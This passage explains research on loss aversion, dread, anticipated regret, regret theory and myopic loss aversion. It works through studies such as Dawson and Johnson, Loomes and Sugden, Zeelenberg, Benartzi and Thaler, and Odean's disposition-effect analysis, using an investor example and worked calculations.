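In *Asymmetric Anticipatory Emotions and Economic Preferences*, Dawson and Johnson (2026) used an earlier and longer stretch of the same UK survey, with 13,969 people and about nine yearly interviews each. Every year, people said whether they were financially better off, worse off or about the same as the year before. They also completed a questionnaire about their mood, sleep and worries, which the researchers scored from 0 to 36, with higher scores meaning greater well-being.

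The regression in effect compares each person's well-being in years when she said her finances had improved or worsened with her own well-being in years when she said they were about the same, adjusting for other changes in her life. On average, well-being was 1.06 points lower in the worse years and 0.52 points higher in the better ones. The ratio of the drop to the rise is 2.05, which Dawson and Johnson treat as an estimate of λ.

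The ratio equals λ only if typical losses and typical gains are about the same size, which is unknown because nobody said how much better or worse off they were. If a typical bad year cost people £4,000 and a typical good year brought them £2,000, someone who weighed every pound equally would show a ratio of 2 with no loss aversion. If good years usually involve the larger sums, the true λ is higher than 2.05. This result is also not independent of the UK half of the study by Boyce and colleagues, since many of the same people answered both sets of questions.

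| Source of the estimate | λ | Value of the toss |
|---|---|---|
| Merkle, expected returns | 2.2 | −10 |
| Merkle, experienced returns | 1.2 | +40 |
| Merkle, experienced returns in the separate sample | 1.99 | +0.5 |
| Boyce and colleagues, large income changes in Germany | about 2 | about 0 |
| Dawson and Johnson, better or worse off | 2.05 | −2.5 |

Even the income studies, taken at face value, give a player no strong reason to refuse the toss.

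### Why the results differ

Boyce and colleagues' result counts against the view that losses and gains feel equally strong. They also present it as a challenge to the idea that loss aversion is only a forecasting error, but they didn't ask people to predict how a change in income would feel, so they can't show that such predictions are accurate. People could expect a λ of 4 and experience a λ of 2, as in Merkle's separate sample. The remaining dispute is whether losses feel about twice as strong as gains or only slightly stronger.

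The size of the stakes may explain the results of the gambling experiments. Harinck and colleagues (2007), in *When Gains Loom Larger Than Losses*, found that gains outweighed losses when the amounts were small, and suggested that people can dismiss a small loss more easily than a large one. Kermer's players stood to lose only a few dollars. But Merkle's investors had more at risk, and in the main survey they too reacted about equally to losses and gains, whether returns were close to zero or further from it.

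Differences in timing don't explain much of the variation in results either. Kermer's students reported their feelings within ten minutes, Merkle's investors looked back over three months, and the income surveys covered a year. The income surveys found the most extra pain from losses, though they should have found the least if that pain faded with time.

How people report their feelings could affect whether a loss seems to feel stronger than an equal gain. McGraw and colleagues (2010), in *Comparing Gains and Losses*, argue that people rating feelings on a scale from bad to good compare losses with other losses and gains with other gains. "Very bad" and "very good" may then look equally far from neutral even if the loss feels stronger. Mellers, Yin and Berman (2021), in *Reconciling Loss Aversion and Gain Seeking*, describe how McGraw's team asked people to imagine an even chance of winning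 or losing $200. People rated the win and the loss as almost equally intense, but when they compared the two directly, most said the loss would feel more intense. The direct comparisons also better predicted who would accept the bet.

Another explanation, from Mellers and colleagues, is that researchers often assume people start from a neutral mood. In one experiment, 151 people rated their current mood 1.34 on average, on a scale from −5 to +5. They expected to feel 4.26 after winning $200 and −3.54 after losing it. The win looks stronger when measured from zero, but relative to their starting mood, it adds 2.92 and the loss takes away 4.88. An average of 4.26 on a scale that stops at 5 also suggests that some people had no room to report a bigger gain. The pattern reversed when the starting point was unpleasant. People who imagined earning $20,000 expected a $10,000 raise to change their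 feelings about three times as much as a $10,000 cut, while those who imagined earning $60,000 expected the cut to matter more.

These criticisms can't explain the forecasting error, because Kermer's students and Merkle's investors used the same scales to forecast their feelings and to report them, and Kermer and colleagues subtracted each student's starting mood. But they do make the experienced λ of 1.2 less certain, because a bad-to-good scale may have hidden some of the extra pain.

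The UK income surveys have the opposite problem. Their questionnaire was designed to detect distress, and in the version Boyce and colleagues used, the average score was under 2 out of 12. Most people's scores could get much worse but could hardly improve, so the questionnaire would pick up the harm from losses more easily than the benefit from gains. The German result is more convincing because average life satisfaction was about 7 out of 10, which left room for scores to rise or fall.

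The most important difference is probably between losing money in a portfolio and losing part of one's standard of living. A fall in share prices can leave an investor's daily life unchanged, while a fall in income may mean a smaller flat or an unpaid bill, and the shortfall recurs every month. Falls in income are also more likely to accompany a redundancy or a divorce than rises in income are to accompany an equally good event, and statistical adjustment can only partly correct for that.

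Losses of savings may fall in between. *A growing socioeconomic divide*, a study of Americans around the Great Recession, found that losing half of one's assets raised financial strain by 0.08 standard deviations, while doubling them lowered it by 0.04. The loss again had twice the effect of the gain, but both effects were very small. Among people with the largest losses, nearly all of whom ended up with no assets, strain rose by 0.55 standard deviations.

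If a player has savings, losing £100 on the toss is more like a bad quarter in the market than a pay cut, so Merkle's figures are the better guide to how the loss will feel. The income studies are a better guide for someone who needs the £100 for rent.

There is also some evidence that loss aversion in choice doesn't come from expecting losses to feel worse. In *Models of affective decision-making*, Charpentier, De Neve and colleagues (2016) found in three samples that losses had no larger effect than gains on the feelings people reported, but that people gave feelings about losses more weight when choosing. In a review of such work, Sokol-Hessner and Rutledge (2018) conclude that happiness after a gain or loss is unrelated to how loss averse a person is when choosing. If so, the people who refuse the most bets aren't the ones losses hurt most, and correcting their forecasts of how losses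 will feel might not change their choices.

### Dread before the result

Comparing the forecast of a loss with the loss itself leaves out the time in between. Suppose Laura lies awake for much of November because her shares may fall further. In December she finds that she minds the £200 loss less than she expected, as Kermer's students did, but she has still spent weeks dreading it. She would have felt the same dread if the shares had recovered in December, so it is a drawback of taking the risk whether she wins or loses.

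Dawson and Johnson measured how expecting a loss affects well-being, using another question from the UK survey, which asked people how they expected their finances to be in a year's time. In years when people expected to be worse off, their well-being was 0.58 points lower than when they expected no change. This is more than half the drop in years when they said they were already worse off. When they expected to be better off, their well-being was only 0.09 points higher. The ratio of dread to pleasant anticipation is 6.19, about three times the ratio for losses and gains that had already happened. Dawson and Johnson suggest that looking forward to something good is a mixed feeling because it includes impatience, while dread is simply unpleasant.

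The figure of 6.19 is very imprecise because it comes from dividing by a small number. The confidence interval for pleasant anticipation runs from 0.03 to 0.16, which alone would allow a ratio anywhere from below 4 to above 20. As with actual gains and losses, nobody stated amounts. Low mood may also make people pessimistic about money, in which case some of the apparent dread causes the gloomy forecast rather than resulting from it. It seems fairly safe to conclude that dread outweighs pleasant anticipation, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

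Dread also depends on how long a person has to wait. Dawson and Johnson describe an experiment by George Loewenstein in which people would pay more to avoid an electric shock a year away than one three days away. Their model adds the feelings during the wait to the value of the outcome. In a worked example, they assume each period of waiting produces anticipation worth 5% of the outcome.

The same assumption can be applied to the toss if the player has to wait for the result. With Merkle's λ of 1.2, the result itself is worth +40. If dread outweighs pleasant anticipation by six to one, each period of waiting adds ½ × 200 × 0.05 = 5 for the possible win and subtracts ½ × 100 × 0.05 × 6 = 15 for the possible loss. Each period therefore lowers the bet's value by 10, and after four periods the bet is worth nothing. The 5% is invented for illustration, but the general point doesn't depend on it.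 A bet that is worth taking when the coin lands at once may not be worth taking when the result is months away. Dread is therefore a poor reason to refuse Samuelson's toss, which is over in seconds, but a better reason to refuse an investment like Laura's.

Dawson and Johnson think dread might also explain part of the forecasting error, if people who imagine a loss include the misery of waiting for it. This explanation could apply to Merkle's investors, who rated the next three months. It fits Kermer's students less well, since they predicted how they would feel after the coin landed.

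How much dread affects the risks people take is less clear. Among 6,839 people in the UK survey, those whose dread most outweighed their pleasant anticipation rated themselves slightly less willing to take risks. Each standard deviation more of this imbalance went with a rating 0.13 points lower on a ten-point scale. About two-thirds of this difference disappeared when Dawson and Johnson adjusted for personality, mainly because anxious people tended both to feel more dread and to avoid risk. Once they also adjusted for reactions to actual gains and losses, the rest was too small to distinguish from zero.

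## Allowing for regret before choosing

Dread comes before the result of a bet and regret comes after it, but a person can expect regret and take it into account before choosing. This is called *anticipated regret*. It may lead one player to refuse a coin bet, thinking, "I'd kick myself if I lost," and another to accept, thinking, "I'd kick myself if I said no and then the coin landed my way." Whether it makes people cautious or bold depends largely on what they expect to find out afterwards.

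### Regret theory

In 1982 several researchers independently published very similar theories of how regret affects choice. Bell (1982), in *Regret in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, argued that expected utility theory may seem to fail only because it describes outcomes in money alone. People may also care about regret and give up some financial return to avoid it.

Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden, economists at the University of Newcastle, called their version *regret theory*. In *The history of 'Regret Theory'*, Sugden (2015) recalls Loomes asking him why economists think rationality requires *transitivity*, which means that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must also prefer A to C. Sugden replied that he didn't think the requirement had any real justification.

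In their theory, the value of an outcome is its ordinary utility plus a feeling that depends on what the rejected option would have paid. The feeling is either regret or its opposite, "rejoicing", which comes from finding that the rejected option would have been worse. To compare options A and B, a player considers every *state of the world*, meaning every way that chance could turn out. She chooses A if

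Σ *p*ₛ × *Q*(*u*(*A*ₛ) − *u*(*B*ₛ)) > 0,

where *p*ₛ is the probability of state *s*, and *u*(*A*ₛ) and *u*(*B*ₛ) are the utilities of what A and B pay in that state. The function *Q* turns each difference in utility into a weight that includes regret and rejoicing. It treats the two options alike, so a difference of −10 counts exactly as much against A as a difference of +10 counts for it.

If *Q* is a straight line, the player makes the same choices as someone who maximises expected utility. Loomes and Sugden were interested in a *Q* that is *convex* for positive differences, meaning it curves upwards, so doubling a difference more than doubles its weight. Missing out on £20 is then worse than missing out on £10 twice.

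A wish to avoid one large regret can lead the same person to gamble and to insure. Suppose that utility equals money and *Q* squares each difference but keeps its sign. A player can choose between £10 for certain and a ticket with a one-in-ten chance of £100, which both have an expected value of £10. The ticket leaves her £90 better off than the certain £10 with probability 0.1 and £10 worse off with probability 0.9, so it scores 0.1 × 90² − 0.9 × 10² = +720, and she takes it. Now suppose she faces a one-in-ten chance of losing £100 and can insure against it for £10. Insurance also leaves her £90 better off than going uninsured with probability 0.1 and £10 worse off with probability 0.9, so she buys it.

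An older rule, *minimax regret*, ignores probabilities. *The use of crying over spilled milk* (Zeelenberg, 1999) describes this principle, which researchers discussed in the 1950s. A person works out the largest regret each option could cause and picks the option with the smallest. In the toss example, declining could mean missing £200, while accepting could cost only £100, so she accepts. But she would also accept if her chance of winning were one in a thousand, so the rule is a poor guide for anyone who knows the odds.

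### Circular preferences

A convex *Q* can produce preferences that go round in a circle. Take three bets on the same three equally likely states:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | £0 | £10 | £20 |
| B | £10 | £20 | £0 |
| C | £20 | £0 | £10 |

Each bet offers the same three prizes with the same chances, so a player who maximises expected utility is indifferent between them. A pays £10 less than B in two of the states and £20 more in the third. Squaring these differences while keeping their signs gives the £20 gain more weight than the two £10 shortfalls combined, so A scores ⅓ × (−100 − 100 + 400) ≈ +67 against B. The same calculation shows that B beats C and C beats A.

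The traditional objection is that a dealer could use such a person as a "money pump". Suppose she holds B, and the dealer offers to swap it for A if she pays a fee. By the same formula, she will pay up to about £2.43. At £2 a swap, she trades B for A, A for C and C for B, which leaves her with her original bet and £6 less. After five swaps she has paid £10, the expected value of the bet, and she is still willing to trade.

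Loomes and Sugden reply that rationality does not require transitive preferences from someone who cares about regret. Having A after rejecting B is a different experience from having A after rejecting C, because she compares A with the option she rejected. She can therefore prefer A to B, B to C and C to A without contradicting herself.

They also dispute that she can be ruined. In *Some implications of a more general form of regret theory* (1987), Loomes and Sugden extend the theory to choices among more than two options, and show that under this version a person with circular preferences between pairs will not keep trading forever and can't be bankrupted that way. The example suggests why. Each of the three bets is the best in one state, the second best in another and the worst in the third, so if she considers them all together, she has no reason to prefer any of them or to pay for a swap.

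In *An axiomatic foundation for regret theory*, Sugden (1993) derives a form of the theory from axioms similar to those the statistician Leonard Savage used for expected utility, but without transitivity. When there are more than two options, the preference between any two of them can depend on what else is available. For example, the availability of C can affect someone's choice between A and B, because she may regret not choosing C.

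This is a good answer to the claim that circular preferences must lead to ruin. It works less well for a person who considers only the current swap, because she could pay several fees before she noticed what was happening.

### Testing the theory

Regret theory makes an unusual prediction: a choice can depend on how the prizes of two bets line up, even when each bet's chances stay the same. Loomes tested this in 1988 using bets on tickets numbered from 1 to 100. In one version, the prizes fell on different tickets:

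| | Tickets 1–40 | Tickets 41–100 |
|---|---|---|
| A | prize | £0 |
| B | £0 | £12 |

In another version, they overlapped:

| | Tickets 1–40 | Tickets 41–60 | Tickets 61–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | prize | £0 | £0 |
| B | £12 | £12 | £0 |

Both versions give A a 40% chance of its prize and B a 60% chance of £12. Loomes measured how large A's prize had to be for people to find the two bets equally good. Under expected utility theory, that prize must be the same in both versions. For someone who values every pound equally, it is £18.

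With squared differences, the answers are £14.70 when the prizes fall on different tickets and £20.49 when they overlap. A player who chooses B and sees ticket 20 drawn misses all of A's prize if the prizes fall on different tickets. If they overlap, she still wins £12, so she has less to regret, and A needs a bigger prize to be as attractive as B.

The average answers were £17.52 and £22.58, according to figures the economist Han Bleichrodt presented at the 2015 conference session where Sugden spoke. The gap of about £5 is in the direction the theory predicts and close to the £5.79 that squaring would give.

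But B's £12 also appears in one column of the first table and two columns of the second. People may give a prize more weight when they see it twice, even if its total probability hasn't changed. Economists call this an *event-splitting effect*. It would make B more attractive in the second table and raise the prize that A needs, even if nobody thought about regret.

An experimenter can separate the explanations by showing B's prize in two columns each time. Suppose A pays £20 on tickets 1–40. B pays £12 on tickets 41–80 and 81–100 in the first version, and on tickets 1–40 and 81–100 in the second. With squared differences, A scores higher in the first version, by 160 to 86.4, and B scores higher in the second, by 28.8 to 25.6. So if regret matters in the way the theory assumes, some people should still switch from A to B. Chris Starmer and Sugden later tested for both effects and found that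 event splitting explained much of what earlier experiments had attributed to regret.

Another piece of evidence, *preference reversal*, is open to a similar doubt. Most people choose a 97% chance of $4 over a 31% chance of $16, but most also put a higher price on the 31% chance. Loomes and Sugden argued in 1983 that this could be a circular preference. A person might prefer the likely $4 to the unlikely $16, the unlikely $16 to some sum of cash, and that sum to the likely $4.

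Sarah Lichtenstein, one of the psychologists who discovered preference reversals, visited them that summer and was not persuaded. Sugden recalls that she saw them as armchair economists who would have known better if they had run experiments. They began running experiments the following May, after asking their university for £420 and getting £210. The main alternative explanation for preference reversals is that people think differently when they name a price than when they choose. If so, their underlying preferences need not be circular.

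These results weaken the case for the formula, but they don't show that people ignore regret. Better evidence comes from experiments that change what people will learn about the option they reject.

### What the player expects to find out

The formula assumes that a player will learn what the rejected option would have paid, but in real life she often won't. Suppose, ignoring rejoicing, that for every pound she falls short of the other option, she feels regret equivalent to losing another *r* pounds. If she accepts the recurring toss, she always knows that declining would have paid nothing, but if she declines, she can regret it only if someone tosses the coin anyway.

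| | No toss if she declines | Coin tossed either way |
|---|---|---|
| Value of accepting | 50 − 50*r* | 50 − 50*r* |
| Value of declining | 0 | −100*r* |

With *r* at 1.5, accepting is worth −25. Declining is worth 0 if nobody tosses the coin, so she declines. But if she will see the coin land either way, declining is worth −150, so she accepts.

If the coin isn't tossed after she refuses, regret affects her choice in the same way as loss aversion with a λ of 1 + *r*. If she will see the coin land either way, accepting is better by 50 + 50*r*, so the more she minds regret, the stronger her reason to take the bet. Samuelson's colleague could therefore have refused because he anticipated regret rather than because he was averse to losses as such, but only if he didn't expect to see the coin land after saying no.

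In *Consequences of regret aversion* (1996), Zeelenberg, Beattie and colleagues tested whether expected feedback affects choices in this way. Earlier studies had found that anticipated regret made people choose safer options. Zeelenberg and colleagues suspected that this was because the safe option in those studies also kept people from finding out what they had missed.

In three experiments, people chose between a safer and a riskier gamble that were equally attractive. Everyone expected to learn the result of the gamble they chose. Some also expected to learn the result of the safer gamble whatever they chose. Most of this group chose the safer gamble, which meant never finding out what the riskier one would have paid. Others expected to learn the result of the riskier gamble whatever they chose, and they chose the riskier gamble more often than the first group. The pattern held for gains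 and losses, and for pairs of gambles with higher and lower risk.

Curiosity can't easily explain these results, because a curious person would pick the gamble whose result would otherwise stay hidden and so learn both results. In one of the experiments, participants explained their choices. Zeelenberg reports that those who expected feedback on one of the gambles mentioned regret more often than a control group who expected none on the gamble they rejected. This supports the idea that regret caused the difference. But because the gambles were otherwise equally attractive, even a slight wish to avoid regret could have determined the choice. The experiments don't show how much money people would give up to avoid it.

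The effect also appears outside abstract gambles. Zeelenberg and Beattie (1997), in *Consequences of regret aversion 2*, found that expecting feedback on the rejected option could increase risk taking in investment decisions and in bargaining over how to split a sum of money. In the bargaining game, a generous offer is the safe choice because the other person will probably accept it. But if the player knows she will find out how little she could have offered, she may regret a generous offer, so a lower, riskier one looks better. In a study of consumers, Inman and Zeelenberg found that people were more likely to choose a risky product when they expected feedback on it, and less likely when they expected feedback on the safer product. The effect was larger when switching products later would cost more.

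The Dutch Postcode Lottery draws a postcode, so people who didn't buy a ticket can learn from their neighbours' celebrations that they would have won. In the ordinary State Lottery, someone without a ticket has no number to check. At the 2015 session, Zeelenberg presented a survey comparing the two. The more people expected to regret not playing the Postcode Lottery, the more likely they thought they were to play, with a coefficient of 0.29. For the State Lottery the coefficient was 0.10, too small to distinguish from zero. People who already intend to play may say that they would regret missing out, so the survey can't prove that expecting regret makes people buy tickets. But that wouldn't explain why the link was stronger for the Postcode Lottery.

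More recent work suggests that feedback in general increases risk taking. *Feedback-induced dispositional changes in risk preferences* found this consistently across seven experiments with 538 participants. The paper argues that feedback changes people's attitude to risk, whereas a common explanation is that people who see results learn the true odds. Avoiding regret could contribute to this change when people see what both options would have paid, because those who choose the safe option then see the big wins they passed up.

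### Reminding people of regret

Other researchers keep the feedback the same and ask people to think about regret before they choose. Liu and Liu (2025), in *Can anticipated regret promote rationality?*, did this in three experiments with a computer game in which players inflate balloons. Each pump adds 10 points, and players can stop at any time and keep what they have. If the balloon bursts, which happens at a random moment, they lose all the points from that balloon. Each person played ten balloons after three practice rounds.

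Before the game, half of the 133 students in the first experiment described a bad decision they strongly regretted, and then imagined how they would feel if they took a risk in the game and lost everything. The others described a routine activity such as taking a bus. On balloons that didn't burst, the regret group averaged 6.05 pumps and the others 7.29.

The second experiment, with 136 students, found a similar effect and no sign that it depended on how much people generally liked risk. The reduction was 0.84 pumps for people who disliked risk and 1.26 for those who liked it, a difference well within chance. These figures don't support Liu and Liu's claim, in their discussion, that the effect was especially strong among people who disliked risk.

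In the third experiment, some of the 161 participants had only three seconds to decide on each pump. Without the time limit, the regret exercise reduced the average from 7.90 pumps to 5.57. With the limit, the averages were 5.74 and 5.45, and the difference was not statistically significant. Liu and Liu suggest that hurried people have no time to imagine how they will feel. The time limit may also have already made players so cautious that the exercise could do little to reduce their pumping further.

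| Experiment | Pumps without the regret exercise | Pumps with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.29 | 6.05 |
| 2, people who like risk | 7.74 | 6.48 |
| 2, people who dislike risk | 6.46 | 5.62 |
| 3, no time limit | 7.90 | 5.57 |
| 3, three seconds per pump | 5.74 | 5.45 |

People who had done the regret exercise were also more satisfied with their choices. In the first experiment they averaged 4.48 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.85 for the others. Liu and Liu say that this benefit persisted under time pressure, but with the three-second limit the averages were nearly the same, at 4.60 and 4.50.

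The exercise was one-sided. It asked people to imagine regretting a risk that went wrong, but not regretting that they stopped at 40 points when the balloon would have held 100. The game is one-sided too, because a player who stops never learns how much further she could have gone. Stopping therefore protects her from regret, just as declining a bet does when nobody tosses the coin. Asking people to imagine missing out on points, or showing them when each balloon would have burst, might well have made them pump more.

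Recalling a painful mistake may also put people in a low or cautious mood, which describing a bus journey would not. The experiments don't show that anticipated regret promoted rationality, despite the question in the title. Liu and Liu measured pumps and satisfaction, but a player can be pleased with a cautious choice that left her with far fewer points. Whether stopping earlier was wise depends on how many points it gained or lost.

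The same sort of prompt can be useful elsewhere. Zeelenberg describes a study in which people who had thought about the regret they might feel after unsafe sex took fewer sexual risks over the next five months. In another study, consumers who had thought about how much they would regret a wrong decision became more likely to buy an expensive, well-known brand than a cheaper, lesser-known one that might have been better. The well-known brand cost more, but choosing it protected them from blaming themselves.

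### Choosing not to know

A person can also avoid regret by avoiding information. When Laura is deciding between the company's shares and the index fund, she knows she will hear how the fund has done, because the news reports the index every evening. If she buys the shares, she will be able to compare the two, but if she buys the fund, she never has to look up the share price. Anticipated regret then gives her a reason to choose the fund, even if she thinks the shares are just as good an investment. But if her brother buys the shares and talks about them every Sunday, she will find out what she missed, so choosing the fund no longer protects her from regret.

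The comparison also hurts less when it is hard to make. In a study that Zeelenberg presented at the 2015 session, people imagined choosing one of the last two lottery tickets in a shop and winning a €15 token, while the next customer won a €50 token with the other ticket. Their regret averaged about 4.7 on a nine-point scale when both tokens were for books or both were for liquor, but about 3.8 when one was for books and the other for liquor, although the missed prize was worth €35 more either way. Someone trying to avoid regret might therefore prefer investments that are hard to compare with anything else, which would also make it harder for her to notice that she was doing badly.

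Zeelenberg notes that people who anticipate regret may instead put off the decision, either to gather more information, which can improve the choice, or just to avoid choosing wrongly. But if Laura keeps her money in a bank account while she decides, she is also making a choice, and she may regret it if both the shares and the fund go up.

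## Holding an investment: how often to look and when to sell

Once Laura has bought her shares, she has to decide how often to check the price and, eventually, whether to sell. Checking can make a good investment look bad to someone who is loss averse.

The recurring bet shows why. With λ at 2.25 and no curvature, one toss is worth −12.5, so a player who judges two tosses one at a time values them at −25 and refuses both. If she looks only at the total, she has a one-in-four chance of winning £400, a one-in-two chance of winning £100 and a one-in-four chance of losing £200. The pair is then worth

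¼ × 400 + ½ × 100 − ¼ × 2.25 × 200 = +37.5,

and she accepts. Her λ and the odds are the same as before. But in half of all pairs she wins one toss and loses the other, and if she sees only the total, she never notices the £100 loss.

The more tosses she judges together, the more loss averse she has to be to refuse them:

| Tosses judged together | λ above which she refuses |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 |
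| 3 | 5 |
| 10 | about 14.5 |

### Myopic loss aversion

Benartzi and Thaler (1993), in *Myopic Loss Aversion and the Equity Premium Puzzle*, used Samuelson's bet to make the same point about shares. They wrote that his colleague could sensibly accept two or more tosses as long as he didn't have to watch them played out. They called the combination of loss aversion and frequent checking *myopic loss aversion*.

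Their argument depends on the difference between how long a person invests for and how often she adds up her gains and losses, which they call the *evaluation period*. Someone saving for a retirement 30 years away may still feel a gain or loss every three months, when she opens a letter from her fund. She will then choose much as if she were investing for only three months.

Benartzi and Thaler describe an asset that returns 8% a year on average, with a standard deviation of 20%. If its returns follow a bell curve and each period's return is independent of the last, an investor's chance of seeing a loss depends heavily on how often she looks.

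| How often she looks | Chance of a loss since the last look | Losses seen in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Every trading day | 49% | about 1,200 |
| Every month | 45% | about 54 |
| Every year | 34% | 3 or 4 |
| Every five years | 19% | usually none |

"Myopic Loss Aversion and the Equity Premium Puzzle" (1995) tries to explain why shares had paid so much more than bonds. Since 1926, US shares had returned about 7% a year after inflation, and Treasury bills less than 1%. Ordinary risk aversion could account for the gap only if investors were absurdly cautious. Someone that cautious would accept a guaranteed $51,209 to live on instead of an even chance of $50,000 or $100,000.

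Benartzi and Thaler took the 1992 version of prospect theory, with λ at 2.25, and drew thousands of samples from the monthly returns of 1926 to 1990. They calculated that an investor who evaluated her portfolio about once a year would find shares and bonds equally attractive. Her best portfolio would then be about half shares, which is roughly what many American university staff held in their pensions. If she evaluated it every 20 years, shares would need to beat bonds by only 1.4 percentage points a year for the two to be equally attractive, compared with the actual 6.5. Benartzi and Thaler call the 5.1-point difference "the price of excessive vigilance".

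A year is a plausible evaluation period, since people file taxes and receive their fullest statements annually. But Benartzi and Thaler inferred it from returns and didn't observe how often investors checked their portfolios. The result also depends on λ. In a simpler version without curvature or decision weights, a λ of 2.25 implied an evaluation period of eight months, and a λ of 2.77 implied twelve. If the lower estimates of λ from the meta-analyses are right, investors would have to check more often than Benartzi and Thaler thought for the explanation to work.

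### Experiments on checking less often

Uri Gneezy and Jan Potters tested the idea in 1997 with Dutch students. In each of nine rounds, a student received some money and chose how much of it to bet. She had a one-third chance of winning two and a half times her stake and a two-thirds chance of losing it, for an average gain of about 17% of the stake. Some students bet and saw the result round by round. Others chose one stake for the next three rounds and then learned the combined result. The first group bet 50.5% of their money on average, and the second group bet 67.4%.

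Haigh and List (2002), in *Do Professional Traders Exhibit Myopic Loss Aversion?*, calculate that under loss aversion, a player who judges each round separately should bet only if her λ is below 1.25, while one who judges three rounds together should bet if it is below about 1.56. At least in this simple form of the theory, the design can therefore reveal a difference only among people whose λ lies between those two figures.

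Haigh and List suspected that professionals would be less affected than students. They repeated the experiment with 64 students and 54 people from the trading floor of the Chicago Board of Trade, some of them clerks and other floor staff. The students bet about 51% of their money when they played round by round and 62.5% when they played in blocks of three. The traders bet about 45% and 75%, so they were affected more than the students. The traders also bet more in blocks when they were staking money they had won earlier in the session, about 60% compared with less than 40% round by round.

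Gneezy, Kapteyn and Potters (2003), in *Evaluation Periods and Asset Prices in a Market Experiment*, let participants trade with one another and found the same pattern in prices. Risky assets sold for more when traders got feedback less often and had fewer chances to change their holdings.

In all these experiments, the people who saw results less often also had to commit themselves for longer. Larson, List and Metcalfe separated these two factors in *Can Myopic Loss Aversion Explain the Equity Premium Puzzle?* (2016). They invited professional currency traders to try a new trading platform, without telling them it was an experiment. For two weeks, each trader could move a pretend £1,000,000 in and out of a fund linked to the US dollar, and received credit worth 1/500 of any profit. Some saw the fund's price every second and others only every four hours, but everyone could trade at any time.

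Over the last fifth of the experiment, traders who saw prices every four hours kept 36.4% of their money in the fund, compared with 27.4% for those who saw them every second. The difference took more than a week to appear, perhaps because traders first had to learn that the fund tended to rise. The four-hour group also made 53% more profit on average.

The profits don't show that these traders made better decisions. The researchers had designed the fund to rise faster than it fell, so anyone who held more of it could expect to earn more. During one extraordinary week it rose so much that its average return over the experiment was 236%. In both groups, the average profit was higher than the profit of the trader at the 90th percentile, which means that a few enormous winners pulled up the averages. (The groups did differ in the same direction further down. The trader at the 25th percentile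 made money in the four-hour group and lost money in the other.)

The result for risk taking also has weaknesses. About 35% of those who signed up never logged in, and the researchers excluded anyone who never made a trade, which left a final sample of 151 people. *Can Myopic Loss Aversion Explain the Equity Premium Puzzle?* gives the sizes of the two groups in one place and swaps them in another.

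The most realistic test with ordinary savers found no effect. Beshears, Choi and colleagues (2016), in *Does Aggregated Returns Disclosure Increase Portfolio Risk-Taking?*, gave 597 American adults $325 each to divide between four real funds, which held US shares, foreign shares, bonds and short-term debt. Participants could change their portfolio at any time, and after a year they received its value. The researchers paid half of them to look at their returns every week and half to look every six months.

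Participants who expected to look every six months initially put 0.03 percentage points less of their money into shares than those who expected to look every week. The experiment was large enough to rule out an increase of more than 3.6 points. No clear difference emerged during the year either. Beshears and colleagues separately examined the 47% of participants who had refused an even chance of winning $8 or losing $5, since they should have been the most sensitive, but found no reliable effect among them.

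One possible reason is that the study ran in 2008–09. Nearly everyone chose a portfolio before Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, but afterwards news about the stock market would have been hard to avoid. The six-monthly group may have seen plenty of losses without opening their accounts. Real investors also see market news, which limits what a fund manager could achieve by sending fewer statements.

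Beshears and colleagues ran a second experiment to find out why their result differed from the earlier ones. They started with Gneezy and Potters' bet and got the usual effect. The effect disappeared when they changed the possible returns from +250% and −100% to +25% and −10% while keeping the same number of dollars at risk. It also disappeared when people had to wait weeks for the results. The first result is hard to explain with myopic loss aversion, because a player who cares only about dollars gained and lost should have treated the two bets alike.

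Schwaiger, Strucks and Zeisberger (2024), in *The Consequences of Narrow Framing for Risk-Taking*, suspected that earlier experiments had been too small to detect a weaker effect. They recruited 2,245 students in the Netherlands and Austria and tested six versions of the bet. In all six, people who played in blocks of three invested more than those who played round by round. The difference was 12 percentage points in the most realistic version, which used returns of +25% and −10%, lasted 30 rounds and carried each person's balance forward.

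Schwaiger and colleagues make a good case that the effect doesn't depend on extreme returns. But the typical session lasted ten minutes, so they can't show what happens when results take weeks to arrive. Their block group also saw every round's result, but in groups of three, and had to keep each choice for three rounds. The difference between the groups may therefore come as much from being locked into a choice as from looking at results less often.

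| Study | What one group did less often | Extra share of money put at risk, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Gneezy and Potters, students | See results and choose | 16.9 |
| Haigh and List, students | See results and choose | 11.6 |
| Haigh and List, traders | See results and choose | about 30 |
| Schwaiger and colleagues, most realistic version | See results and choose | 12.0 |
| Larson and colleagues, traders | See results | 9.0 |
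| Beshears and colleagues, general public | See results | −0.03 |

So people take more risk when they see results in batches and have to commit for longer. It is much less clear that they take more risk if they simply look less often, which is the usual advice to investors. If Laura checks her shares once a year instead of every day, she may not invest any more, but she will see far fewer losses. That is a benefit in itself if each loss upsets her. Checking less often has little downside unless she misses something that would have given her a good reason to sell.

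### Selling winners and keeping losers

Suppose that in December Laura needs £800. She paid £1,000 for her shares in the company, and they are now worth £800. She also owns shares in a second company, which she bought for £600 and which are now worth £800. If she expects both companies to do equally well, selling the shares that have fallen is usually better for tax, but many investors would sell the ones that have risen.

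The *disposition effect* is investors' tendency to sell investments at a gain sooner than those at a loss. Hersh Shefrin and Meir Statman named it in 1985. The best-known measurement is in Terrance Odean's *Are Investors Reluctant to Realize Their Losses?* (1998), which used 10,000 accounts at a US discount broker between 1987 and 1993.

Odean couldn't simply count sales. When the market is rising, investors own more winners than losers and will sell more winners even if they choose at random. So, on each day that an investor sold something, he looked at every share in her account. A share she sold for more than she had paid was a *realised gain*, and one she could have sold at a profit but kept was a *paper gain*. He classified losses in the same way and calculated two proportions:

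share of gains realised = realised gains ÷ (realised gains + paper gains)

share of losses realised = realised losses ÷ (realised losses + paper losses)

Odean found that investors realised 14.8% of their gains (13,883 realised and 79,658 on paper) but only 9.8% of their losses (11,930 realised and 110,348 on paper). When investors sold something, they were about one and a half times as likely to sell a given winner as a given loser. The pattern reversed in December, when Americans have a last chance to use their losses to reduce that year's tax. EarnForex's *Disposition to Keep Losses and Cut Winners* sets out the same comparison of gains and losses for traders.

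In Odean's data, the winners that investors sold went on to do better than the losers they kept, so later returns did not justify the choice. Over the next year, the winners beat the market by about 2.4 percentage points on average, while the losers lagged behind it by about 1.1. For Laura, a gap of about 3.4 points on £800 would be £27. The gap is an average over many thousands of shares during one period, so it is of very little use in predicting whether a particular loser will recover.

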